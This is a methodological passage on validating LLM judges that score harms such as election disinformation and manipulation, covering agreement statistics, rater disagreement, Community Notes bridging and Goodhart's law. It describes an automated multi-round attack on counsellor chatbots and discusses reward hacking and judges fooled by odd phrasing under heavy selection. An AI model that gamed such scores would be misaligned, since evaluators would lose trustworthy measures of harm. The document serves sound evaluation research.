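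Those false alarms could inflate the measured success rate, because a second model plays the client and rewrites its attack for up to five rounds, stopping when the judge reports harm. If the judge wrongly flagged five in nine harmless dialogues, independently in each round, the test would record a successful attack 98 per cent of the time against a counsellor that never said anything harmful. Nine dialogues are far too few to establish such a rate, but Lee and colleagues' validation doesn't rule out that false alarms account for a good part of the 91 to 99.7 per cent success rates they report.

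### Clear cases and borderline cases

Akbulut and colleagues validated their manipulation judge more thoroughly than most, and published the unflattering results. The judge checks for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, in a chatbot's messages to participants in Google DeepMind's experiments.

The researchers collected clear positive and negative examples of each cue. Two to five outside experts, all professors who study manipulation, deception or persuasion, labelled each set. The judge matched their labels with an accuracy of 0.948, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938.

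A later challenge set contained up to 100 responses for each cue, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge. It included no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples. An updated judge had an accuracy of 0.573 and a precision of 0.699 against their labels.

The choice of items can produce most of this gap. A judge can easily separate "Your children will go hungry if the trams are built" from "The trams would cost £2 billion". It has more trouble with "Many families are worried about what this will cost them", which could be an appeal to fear or a fair summary of public opinion. The challenge set consists largely of sentences like that one. By mixing the two sets, an evaluator could report almost any accuracy in between:

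- 90 per cent clear items: 0.9 × 0.948 + 0.1 × 0.573 ≈ 0.91
- 50 per cent clear items: 0.5 × 0.948 + 0.5 × 0.573 ≈ 0.76

Neither set shows how accurate the judge was in the experiments, because that depends on how many of the chatbot's real responses were borderline. Measuring this would require people to label a random sample of those responses. The raters also changed between the sets, from professors to lay people, so differences in the items may not explain the whole gap.

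The three figures for the clear examples imply that about 39 per cent of the labels were positive and that the judge wrongly flagged nearly 5 per cent of the negatives. If it made errors at the same rates on a service where only 1 per cent of replies contained a cue, about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

Experts also labelled a small number of items from the challenge set. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues.

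An alpha of 0.15 is weak support because it is much closer to chance than to Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. If both labels were equally common, it would correspond to agreement on about 57 per cent of items, compared with 48 per cent for the lay raters. In a sample of 40, that would be 23 items against 19. The researchers give neither the sample size nor a confidence interval, so the difference could be luck. Alpha also doesn't measure the judge's stability, which they could test by running it several times on the same responses or on paraphrases of them. If experts and lay raters agree no more than chance would predict, the written definitions may allow more than one defensible rating for some items.

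The judge is still useful for some comparisons. It found cues more than three times as often when the chatbot was instructed to use them as when it had only a hidden goal, and random errors would tend to shrink such a gap rather than create it. The 8.8 per cent rate for the hidden goal is much less reliable by itself, because false alarms could make up a large part of it. The researchers validated the judge only on conversations about public policy, and sensibly reported cue counts only for those.

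### Comparing judges with pairs of people

A low kappa may mean that the judge is poor or that the question is hard. To tell which, evaluators can check how well people agree with each other on the same items.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge's labels with human labels for a benchmark of habits that could make users emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 86.7 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.71), almost as often as they agreed with each other (88.9 per cent, a kappa of 0.76).

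The researchers ran a second study with 20 replies for each of the nine habits they score. The table gives percent agreement for four of those habits.

| Habit | Person and person | Person and Claude Opus 4.6 | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a personal life | 95.0 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| Imitating human speech habits | 75.0 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
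| Flattery | 90.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95.0 | 82.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| All nine habits | 86.7 | 82.2 | 71.7 | 79.4 |

The average doesn't show how much the results differ between habits. People could usually agree on whether praise went beyond what the user's message deserved, but none of the judges matched them well. With 20 replies per habit, one reply moves the figure for a pair of people by five points, so small differences mean little, but the 20-point gap on flattery is harder to attribute to chance. A judge of election disinformation could likewise match people well on wrong dates and badly on misleading statistics, and a single pooled kappa would not show the difference.

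The judges' mistakes mattered less for ranking models. When Huang and colleagues rescored the replies of all 26 models with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the order hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). The models' violation rates ranged from 13.8 to 67.3 per cent, so a judge could get many individual replies wrong and still rank the models roughly correctly, though it might be a bad choice for deciding whether to block a single reply.

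An LLM judge sometimes agrees with people more than people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three people and two LLM judges scored 80 texts from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, with 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. On whether a score was safe or unsafe, the average kappa between a judge and a person was 0.71 for models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers, compared with 0.62 and 0.68 between two people.

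A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it errs slightly less often than they do, even without unusual insight. If each person gives the consensus answer to a yes-or-no question 85 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others, two people will agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 per cent of the time. A judge that also errs independently but gives the consensus answer 90 per cent of the time will agree with each person 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78 per cent of the time.

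Li and colleagues pooled 1,600 scores from only 80 texts, and many of the scores must have been easy to assign. For example, a recipe for poison clearly doesn't violate the principle on intellectual property. Raters can agree on such scores just by knowing which principles a text could violate, so including them in the pool can raise kappa as well as raw agreement. One of the 20 principles covers political manipulation and election interference, but the paper gives no separate agreement figure for it. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence of how well the judges recognise election disinformation.

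### When judges disagree with each other

Developers often have no human labels and rely on several judges instead. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same 356 answers from GPT-4o mini. In 300 of them, the model gave advice in a regulated field such as finance or made a decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The other 56 responded to requests about violence, crime, self-harm and political misuse. The table gives the judges' alpha on the English versions, with percent agreement in brackets.

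| Question to the judges | Advice and decisions | Violence, crime and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the answer helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

On helpfulness, the judges agreed about 90 per cent of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. Nearly every piece of advice got the same label, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. Alpha can also be too low when one label dominates. The judges agreed almost perfectly that the model hadn't refused to give advice, yet alpha was only 0.40 because a few disagreements about rare refusals lowered it sharply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both percentage agreement and alpha.

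The judges disagreed about safety partly because they used different definitions of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. A more precise definition might settle this dispute, which a vote among the six judges would only hide.

Some judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. In a small manual check, the researchers found this judge better at identifying suitable content than at detecting what was missing. This weakness would matter for election answers, which can mislead voters by leaving out a form of ID they could use.

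Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that handle text, images and sound, has five language models vote on each response and sends 3–2 splits to people. This focuses human effort on the doubtful cases, but people never see an error that all five models share. For MHSafeEval, Lee and colleagues had a second judge rescore the replies of chatbots playing counsellors. It agreed with the first judge between 41 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the chatbot. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the chatbots behaved, which could explain why some replies are harder to judge but does not show which judge is right.

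### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An imperfect judge can still help measure how common a harm is. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of 100,000 posts are election disinformation. A judge can score them all, but people have time to label only 1,000. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the labelled posts to estimate the judge's average error, then corrects the large total:

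estimate = judge's rate in all posts + (people's rate − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

Say the judge flags 13 per cent of the 100,000 posts. In a random sample of 1,000, people flag 100 and the judge flags 120, with 80 in common. Then

estimate = 13% + (10% − 12%) = 11%

The uncertainty comes mainly from the labelled sample. For each post in it, take the human label minus the judge's label (1 for a flag, 0 for none). The difference is 1 for 20 posts, −1 for 40 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0596. The variance of the judge's labels across all the posts is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131. The standard error is

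√(0.0596/1,000 + 0.1131/100,000) ≈ 0.0078

| Method | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 13% | 12.8–13.2% |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 10% | 8.1–11.9% |
| Judge corrected with human labels | 11% | 9.5–12.5% |

The judge's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval isn't corrected for the judge's tendency to flag too many posts. The corrected interval is about a fifth narrower than the one from human labels alone. To match its width without the judge, people would have to label nearly 1,500 posts.

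A less accurate judge can make the interval wider. The judge in the first example, with a kappa of 0.32, disagrees with people on 10 per cent of posts, so the differences between its labels and theirs have a variance of 0.10. The human labels themselves have a variance of only 0.0736, so the simple correction would produce a wider interval than ignoring the judge. Refined versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge's scores less weight.

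The labelled posts must be a random sample of the posts the regulator wants to measure, or evaluators must know how the sampling differed and adjust for it. DeepMind's challenge set wouldn't qualify, because an earlier judge had selected it. The method corrects an average but can't identify which posts the judge got wrong, so it doesn't improve a filter. If the judge makes different mistakes in Spanish and English, each language needs its own correction. The result estimates how many posts the human raters would flag, including any they would flag by mistake.

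### What agreement cannot show

Human raters and an LLM judge can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Three raters who don't look up the official hours, and an LLM judge without access to them, can only guess whether "Polling stations close at six tonight" is true from how plausible it sounds. If they all accept a false closing time, kappa doesn't reveal the error. They can also share a faulty definition, such as one that lets through the accurate but misleading post about rejected postal ballots.

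Agreement also doesn't show whether the errors affect one group more than another. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 posts that people rated harmless, 500 from supporters of each of two parties. If it wrongly flags 10 posts from one side and 50 from the other, it still agrees with people on 94 per cent of the posts.

Measurement theorists therefore look for other kinds of evidence that a score is valid. **Content validity** is the degree to which a score covers everything in the definition. Akbulut and colleagues consulted specialists in psychology, sociology, political science and economics before choosing their eight cues. To test an election-disinformation score, evaluators could ask election officials and voting-rights lawyers to list the forms of disinformation they have seen, then write several examples of each and score them. If the score rises for false voting dates but not for false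 threats of arrest at polling stations, it is incomplete, even if it matches human labels on the dates.

A score has **convergent validity** if it agrees with a different way of measuring the same thing. Professional fact-checkers could rate 300 posts using official records, without seeing the scores, and evaluators could then compare their ratings with the scores. A second language model with the same rubric would be a weaker check because it may make the same mistakes. For example, all three judges that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble with flattery.

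The score also shouldn't change with irrelevant features such as anger, bad spelling or support for a particular party, a property called **discriminant validity**. Evaluators can test this by rewriting each post so that only the irrelevant feature changes. If the claim "Postal votes need two witnesses" is false, it should get the same score whether the writer is calm or furious and whichever party they support.

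A high correlation between two harm scores can be a sign that the judge is confusing the two harms. Across the 26 models in EUDAIMONIA, the rate of expressing emotions correlated at 0.93 with the rate of offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company. Models that do one may tend to do the other, or the judge could be treating any warm reply as a violation of both rules. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need to test the judge on replies that people agree violate only one of the rules.

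**Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts later outcomes. To test it, volunteers could read messages about a fictional election and then say when, where and how they would vote. If messages with higher scores cause more mistakes, the score predicts at least one kind of harm. Akbulut and colleagues considered whether cue counts might predict successful manipulation, which would have let developers estimate that risk before release from a model's writing alone. In their experiments, many more cues led to hardly any more changes of mind, so the idea gained little support. The cue count may still be a fair measure of process harm.

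**Consequential validity** depends on what happens when people act on the score. A platform could turn on a filter based on the score for a random half of its users some weeks before an election. Reviewers would count the legitimate posts it blocks in each language and from each party's supporters, and the platform would ask users in both halves when and how they can vote, then compare their answers. The filter might block "My polling station was shut when I got there at five" because the post resembles false stories about closures. If the report is true, blocking it keeps a useful warning from other voters, whereas using the same score to alert election officials could get the polling station reopened.

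## What counts as the right answer when human judges disagree?

Human labels can test a harm score only if people agree on what the labels should be. Suppose five raters read the post "Officials threw out 12 per cent of postal ballots in our area", which is true of one small precinct but misleading about the city. Three call it misleading and two don't. The usual procedure records "misleading" as the gold label and discards the other two ratings. Whether that makes sense depends on why the two disagreed.

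Human judges may disagree because some of them were careless. A rater on her ninetieth post might miss a word or click the wrong button. Evaluators can catch such mistakes by showing her the same post again a few days later, and can reduce their effect by hiring more raters.

Raters may also disagree because the instructions were unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguous tasks, which leave out context the rater needs, from vague ones, which depend on a poorly defined concept. The task is ambiguous for raters who don't know the citywide rejection rate, and vague for raters who don't know whether a true statement can count as misleading. Better guidelines can remove much of this disagreement.

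Guidelines can't remove a difference in values. Two raters may know the same facts and read the instructions the same way, but one wants platforms to protect voters from misleading statistics and the other doesn't want platforms to judge true statements at all. A rule such as "label every local statistic that lacks the citywide figure as misleading" would make their labels match only because both can follow it, and wouldn't change either rater's mind.

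### When a rater would accept either answer

A single rater may also think that both labels are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They later called it rating indeterminacy, meaning that an item has more than one defensible rating under the instructions given. The paper compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with response-set elicitation, where she picks every option she considers reasonable. For the post about postal ballots, response-set elicitation would let her tick both "misleading" and "not misleading". Forced choice would make her drop one, and her answer would then look the same as that of a rater who is certain.

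Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, nobody can recover their response sets from forced choices unless the options cover every set a rater might give. In a yes-or-no task, adding a third option meaning "both are reasonable" is enough. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings without it.

The lost information matters because, when several labels are acceptable and judges must pick one, people and LLM judges may leave out different ones. Suppose two judges label 100 posts. Careful readers would accept only one label on 60 of them and either label on the other 40. When forced to choose on those 40, most readers pick "not misleading" because they are reluctant to accuse anyone.

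| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear posts | 50 | 60 |
| Matches people's forced choice on the other 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 90% | 70% |
| Answers that fall within people's response sets | 90% | 100% |

Judge A scores better than judge B under forced choice but worse under response sets. Judge A made ten clear mistakes. Judge B made none, but it called 30 posts misleading that most people, when forced to choose, had labeled not misleading.

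Judge B could still be the worse filter, because it would block 30 posts that readers are willing to accept. For filters, Guerdan and colleagues therefore use decision consistency, the proportion of items on which the judge and the raters reach the same decision. An item counts as harmful if at least a chosen share of raters, such as half, would include the harmful label in their response sets. Choosing that share is a policy decision that more ratings can't settle.

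### Five models and one assumption

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models as judges of toxicity, using Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments rated by people. Raters had to pick a single answer, and the data don't distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to assume what proportion of the raters who gave one of those two answers would also have accepted "toxic". They called this proportion β and tried several values. The table shows the decision consistency of two of the judges.

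| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The usual method, which picks the judge that most often matches the majority label, chose Claude at every value of β. At a β of 0.3, Claude's consistency was 0.55, 34.5 per cent below the 0.84 available. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models and reports a loss of up to 31 per cent.

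The 34 per cent figure depends heavily on β. Guerdan and colleagues considered 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, but the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11. Mistral Small's scores also look odd, because if its labels stayed the same throughout, it must have labelled at least 94 per cent of the comments toxic. Raising β moved people's labels towards "toxic" until they matched Mistral Small's. A filter that blocks nearly everything is therefore the best choice only if people would accept "toxic" as a label for almost all comments.

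Measures based on assumed response sets could also lead to a bad choice of model. At a β of 0, one of them led to the choice of Mistral Small, which agreed with people's decisions 6 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for Claude. The experiment is therefore a good argument for asking raters which answers they would accept rather than guessing. Even a small error in the guess can matter, since raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

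In the simulations, careless rating affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, even when raters gave the wrong response set 30 per cent of the time, because the mistakes tend to affect every judge's agreement in similar ways. Careless ratings did distort estimates of how common toxicity was.

### How much a rater's party matters

For political content, the clearest evidence of a difference in values comes from a survey experiment reported in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed false headlines to 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and told them that fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false.

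| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some participants believed the headlines anyway, especially headlines that favoured their own party. But among those who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Democrats also wanted to remove more of the headlines that favoured Republicans (75 per cent) than of those that favoured their own side (64 per cent), while Republicans treated both kinds alike.

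Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans to judge 16 hypothetical cases each. Participants chose to remove posts denying an election result in 69 per cent of cases, though Republicans were split almost evenly. Across all topics, participants removed posts with severe consequences 9 percentage points more often than posts with none. Whether a post was completely false or only misleading made relatively little difference. Meta's and Anthropic's definitions of election misinformation differ on that distinction, which the public may care about less than the people who write the definitions do.

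Party seems to matter less when raters describe a post than when they decide what to do about it. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), raters' party affected how they classified a comment's subject (χ² = 22.85, p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it. Even on the subject, Democrats agreed with Republicans as much as with independents (κ = 0.51 for both pairs). *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that crowdworkers' party predicted errors in their ratings of whether political statements were true (p = 0.232), though it could have missed a small effect.

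In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), raters labelled user comments on LGBTQ+ news. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, and raters' politics affected agreement more than their sexual orientation did. The study also found signs that a language model trained on one party's labels could reproduce that party's views, and that models without such training were closer to the Democrats and independents. An LLM judge may therefore have a political leaning even if its instructions don't mention any rater's party.

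In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 people labeled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election as conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire, with more than one label allowed. The average alpha was 0.62 for people and 0.70 for language models, though both figures come from the best-performing combinations. Wang and colleagues report that annotators' political ideology influenced their labels, but with so few annotators it is hard to separate a party's labeling habits from those of a few individuals.

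The instructions may have added to the disagreement. They describe speculation as unverified claims spread "for political advantage", so raters had to guess the author's motive, which is rarely clear from the post. A Democrat and a Republican could easily guess differently.

Nearly all of this evidence compares Americans by party, so it is a poor guide to how raters in India or Brazil would differ. Expertise also seems to matter, though there is less evidence about it. In Google DeepMind's study, experts and lay raters agreed no more often than chance would predict on borderline cases of manipulation.

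### Votes, experts and juries

Majority vote is the usual way to settle a disagreement, and it works well against careless errors, which tend to cancel out when they are independent. Political differences don't cancel out unless the panel is balanced. The next table uses the removal rates from Appel and colleagues to estimate how often a three-person panel would vote to remove a false headline, assuming its members decide independently.

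| Panel | Chance of a majority for removal |
|---|---|
| Three Democrats | 77% |
| Two Democrats, one Republican | 62% |
| One Democrat, two Republicans | 43% |
| Three Republicans | 27% |

Individual Democrats and Republicans differ by 35 percentage points, but all-Democratic and all-Republican panels differ by 50. Larger one-party panels would differ more. An evaluator who recruits whoever is available without asking their party can't tell which row of the table applies.

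Evaluators can address disagreement by choosing a jury and stating its makeup, such as four members from each party and four independents. Anyone who dislikes the verdicts can then see who gave them and ask what a different jury would have said. Somebody still has to decide whether to give the parties equal seats, allocate seats by share of the electorate, or give more seats to the people a message targets. The choice matters because a message telling voters with foreign surnames to bring extra papers might seem like helpful advice to most jurors but a threat to voters with those surnames.

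Experts are the best choice when the disagreement is about facts. An election lawyer can say whether a library card is valid voter ID, and voters who think otherwise would be wrong. But she has no special authority on whether platforms should remove false claims about it. A panel of election officials may also fail to settle a dispute if one party distrusts them, even if they are right about every fact.

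Evaluators can also keep the whole distribution of ratings. For example, they might record that 60 per cent of raters called a post misleading, then test whether the judge predicts that split. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different they are and gives the same result in either order. Unlike a majority vote, this approach distinguishes a 51–49 split from a 95–5 split.

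A filter must still block the post or let it through, so the platform needs a cut-off. The distribution also doesn't show who disagreed. If the judges are split equally between two parties, an overall figure of 60 per cent could mean that 60 per cent of each party called the post misleading, or that 90 per cent of one party and 30 per cent of the other did. Blocking the post would be far more divisive in the second case.

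### How Community Notes scores agreement across camps

X, the social media platform, tries to avoid such divisive decisions in Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts. Users write notes and rate other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, an approach called bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the core model, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

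r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is this rater's own tendency to do so.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness after the other terms have been taken into account.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The model estimates all these values together from the ratings alone, without data on which party a rater supports. It uses the values that make its predictions most accurate, subject to a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on iᵤ and iₙ as on the viewpoints, so the model tends to attribute a rating to shared politics where possible. A note is shown if iₙ is at least 0.40 and gets the status "not helpful" if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

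Suppose 90 right-leaning raters (fᵤ = 1) and 10 left-leaning raters (fᵤ = −1) rate three notes, with "helpful" worth 1 and "not helpful" worth 0. Let μ be 0.2 and every iᵤ be 0, and ignore the penalties.

| Note | Right: helpful | Left: helpful | Simple average | iₙ | fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a left-wing candidate | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Correct polling hours | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
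| Accurate correction of a right-wing fraud claim | 20% | 90% | 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.35 | No |

For the attack note, μ + iₙ + fₙ must equal 1 and μ + iₙ − fₙ must equal 0, so iₙ is 0.30 and fₙ is 0.50. A simple average would rank this note first because so many of the raters lean right. The model withholds it and shows the note on polling hours, which both sides find helpful.

The model also withholds the accurate correction. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that bridging favours topics users can agree on and may neglect verifiable but contentious claims. Many false claims about elections are of this kind. The voting also takes time, which is a serious drawback on polling day, and no note can appear if nobody volunteers to write one in the right language. Meta modelled its programme on X's, so these limits matter beyond one platform.

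Agreement across camps doesn't make a note true, either, since both sides can share a mistake.

X's model represents viewpoint with only one dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data) and expects to add dimensions as the data grow. For now, the model can't easily represent a dispute that cuts across the main political divide. For example, a note on a border conflict might please both American camps but anger most raters from one of the countries involved, and it could still pass if those raters are few.

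A note's status may also depend on a few very active people. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) draws on 18.2 million ratings from 733,750 raters and finds that such a minority affects whether statuses are stable. Researchers can study this because X publishes both the code and the ratings, which makes note statuses easier for outsiders to check than most other harm scores. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the scoring independently, and 99.7 per cent of its results matched the statuses X had assigned.

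### Is a neutral score possible?

A critic could object that every method so far involves a political choice. A majority vote favours whichever group supplies more raters, and bridging favours whatever both camps already accept. Definitions aren't neutral either. Elections are sometimes stolen, but Wang and colleagues list claims of "stolen elections" among their examples of conspiracy.

The strongest reply is to accept the point but argue, as Wallach and colleagues did about hate speech, that people can at least challenge a choice that is written down. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) put this into practice in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. Across six workshops, 23 people discussed Corvi and colleagues' definition of "erasure", a harm that includes denying that a group exists or has suffered. Participants largely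 accepted the definition but found gaps and disputed some of its boundaries.

One pattern in that definition illustrates both the objection and the reply. It counts "advocating for non-differentiated treatment" as erasure, such as saying that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" because of some characteristic. Many opponents of affirmative action hold that view on principle. They would probably never learn that a classifier had marked their posts as harmful, but they can find this line in a published list and argue against it.

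Participants could object to the definition, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used the workshops to improve it, not to give participants full authority over it. A developer could hold similar workshops and ignore every complaint.

Human judges can also disagree about whether a model is politically even-handed. Before launching a model, Anthropic scores how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially the model responds to prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence scores poorly. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent.

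As with DisElect's overall refusal rate, a single percentage doesn't show whether one party gets worse answers than the other. To find out, evaluators would need to know which party each failure disadvantages.

The test also depends on which questions deserve balance. Equal treatment is reasonable for whether to raise taxes, but not for whether library cards are valid voter ID, where one answer is wrong. Whether ID laws reduce turnout is harder to classify, because people dispute what the evidence shows. To decide whether to include that question in the test, a developer has to judge whether both answers deserve a similar defence.

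Two defensible scores can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose one user asks for an essay against special treatment for some group and another asks for one in favour. A model that writes both equally well is even-handed, but the first essay could count as erasure. If the model refuses only the first, it avoids erasure but fails the test of even-handedness. Better raters or clearer guidelines can't resolve this conflict, so the developer has to decide which score takes priority.

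Anthropic has published its method and dataset, so a critic who thinks the test treats a settled question as open can remove that question, run the test again and see how much the score changes. Anthropic has also asked three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University and the Foundation for American Innovation, to review how its models handle free expression and political conversations.

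## What happens when the score becomes a target?

Once a developer has chosen a harm score, they can train a model to score better, release the best-scoring of several versions, or block whatever scores badly. Each of these optimises for the score, and a score that matched human judgement beforehand may stop doing so.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Its hypothetical regulator can't observe the goal directly and so acts on a metric. The examples below are invented.

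| Variant | How it arises | Election example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a good score also means choosing errors that improved it | A developer releases the chatbot with the fewest flagged replies, partly because the judge happened to miss more of its falsehoods |
| Extremal | Strong selection leads to outputs unlike those on which anyone tested the score | Cautious answers are usually more accurate, so a developer trains for caution until the chatbot won't tell anyone where to vote |
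| Causal | The regulator changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't produce it | Accurate answers often link to the election office, so a developer adds the link to every answer, including the wrong ones |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the metric | A platform pays volunteers for each false post they report, and some write false posts in order to report them |

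The last example is a "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

### How much of an improvement is real

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let an output's score equal its true harm plus an error, where harm and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then gives the harm to expect from an output with a particular score:

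expected harm = average harm + (score − average score) × Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(error))

If harm and error have equal variance, the fraction is 1/2, so an output selected for scoring 2 units below average is only 1 unit less harmful on average, and the other unit is error. With a better judge, whose errors have a quarter of the variance of the harm, an output with the same score would be 1.6 units less harmful on average. If both variances are 1, a developer needs to generate only eight drafts and keep the one with the lowest score to get a score about 2 units below average.

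*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because an evaluator who knows the size of the errors can discount the score accordingly. Errors of this kind also can't make selection backfire, because a lower score still means less harm on average, though the reduction in harm is smaller than the reduction in score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors in a metric cause only a weak Goodhart effect. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

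Suppose one draft in a thousand contains odd phrasing that makes an LLM judge give it a perfect score, however misleading it is. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 10 drafts will get one of these about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 drafts, this rises to 63 per cent, and with 10,000 to almost 100. The judge is equally accurate on a typical draft in all three cases, so a validation study on a few hundred ordinary drafts would probably miss the problem.

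### When a proxy can be exploited

An imperfect score would still be safe to optimise if it never ranked a worse system above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a score and a goal "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies (ways for a system to behave) in opposite orders.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner. If it earns points only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

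Giving different harms equal weight can cause the same problem. A pass-or-fail rate might count a wrong polling hour and a false threat of arrest as one failure each. If the threat does three times as much harm, a chatbot that makes two fewer errors about polling hours and one more threat scores better but does more harm.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a score is almost always hackable when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities. Unless the goal treats all policies as equal, the score is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the goal does or treats them all as equal. Restricting the system to policies that already score near the maximum doesn't help. If the system can choose only from a fixed, finite list of policies, an imperfect but unhackable score always exists, although finding it may require knowing the goal.

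A score can be hackable without leading to disaster. It counts as hackable if it puts just two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is arguably too strict. For example, it makes a score for washing dishes hackable if a robot could ignore the dishes and solve climate change instead, though that possibility gives little reason to worry about the score.

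*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. A score that correlates with the goal under an existing policy is hackable if optimising it produces a policy that does worse on the goal than the existing one. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers mislead voters, and training to lower a harm score cuts the rate to 1 per cent when the score indicated 0.1 per cent. The score exaggerated the improvement, but it would be hackable under this definition only if the rate had risen above 2 per cent, say to 3 per cent.

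### How quality rises and then falls

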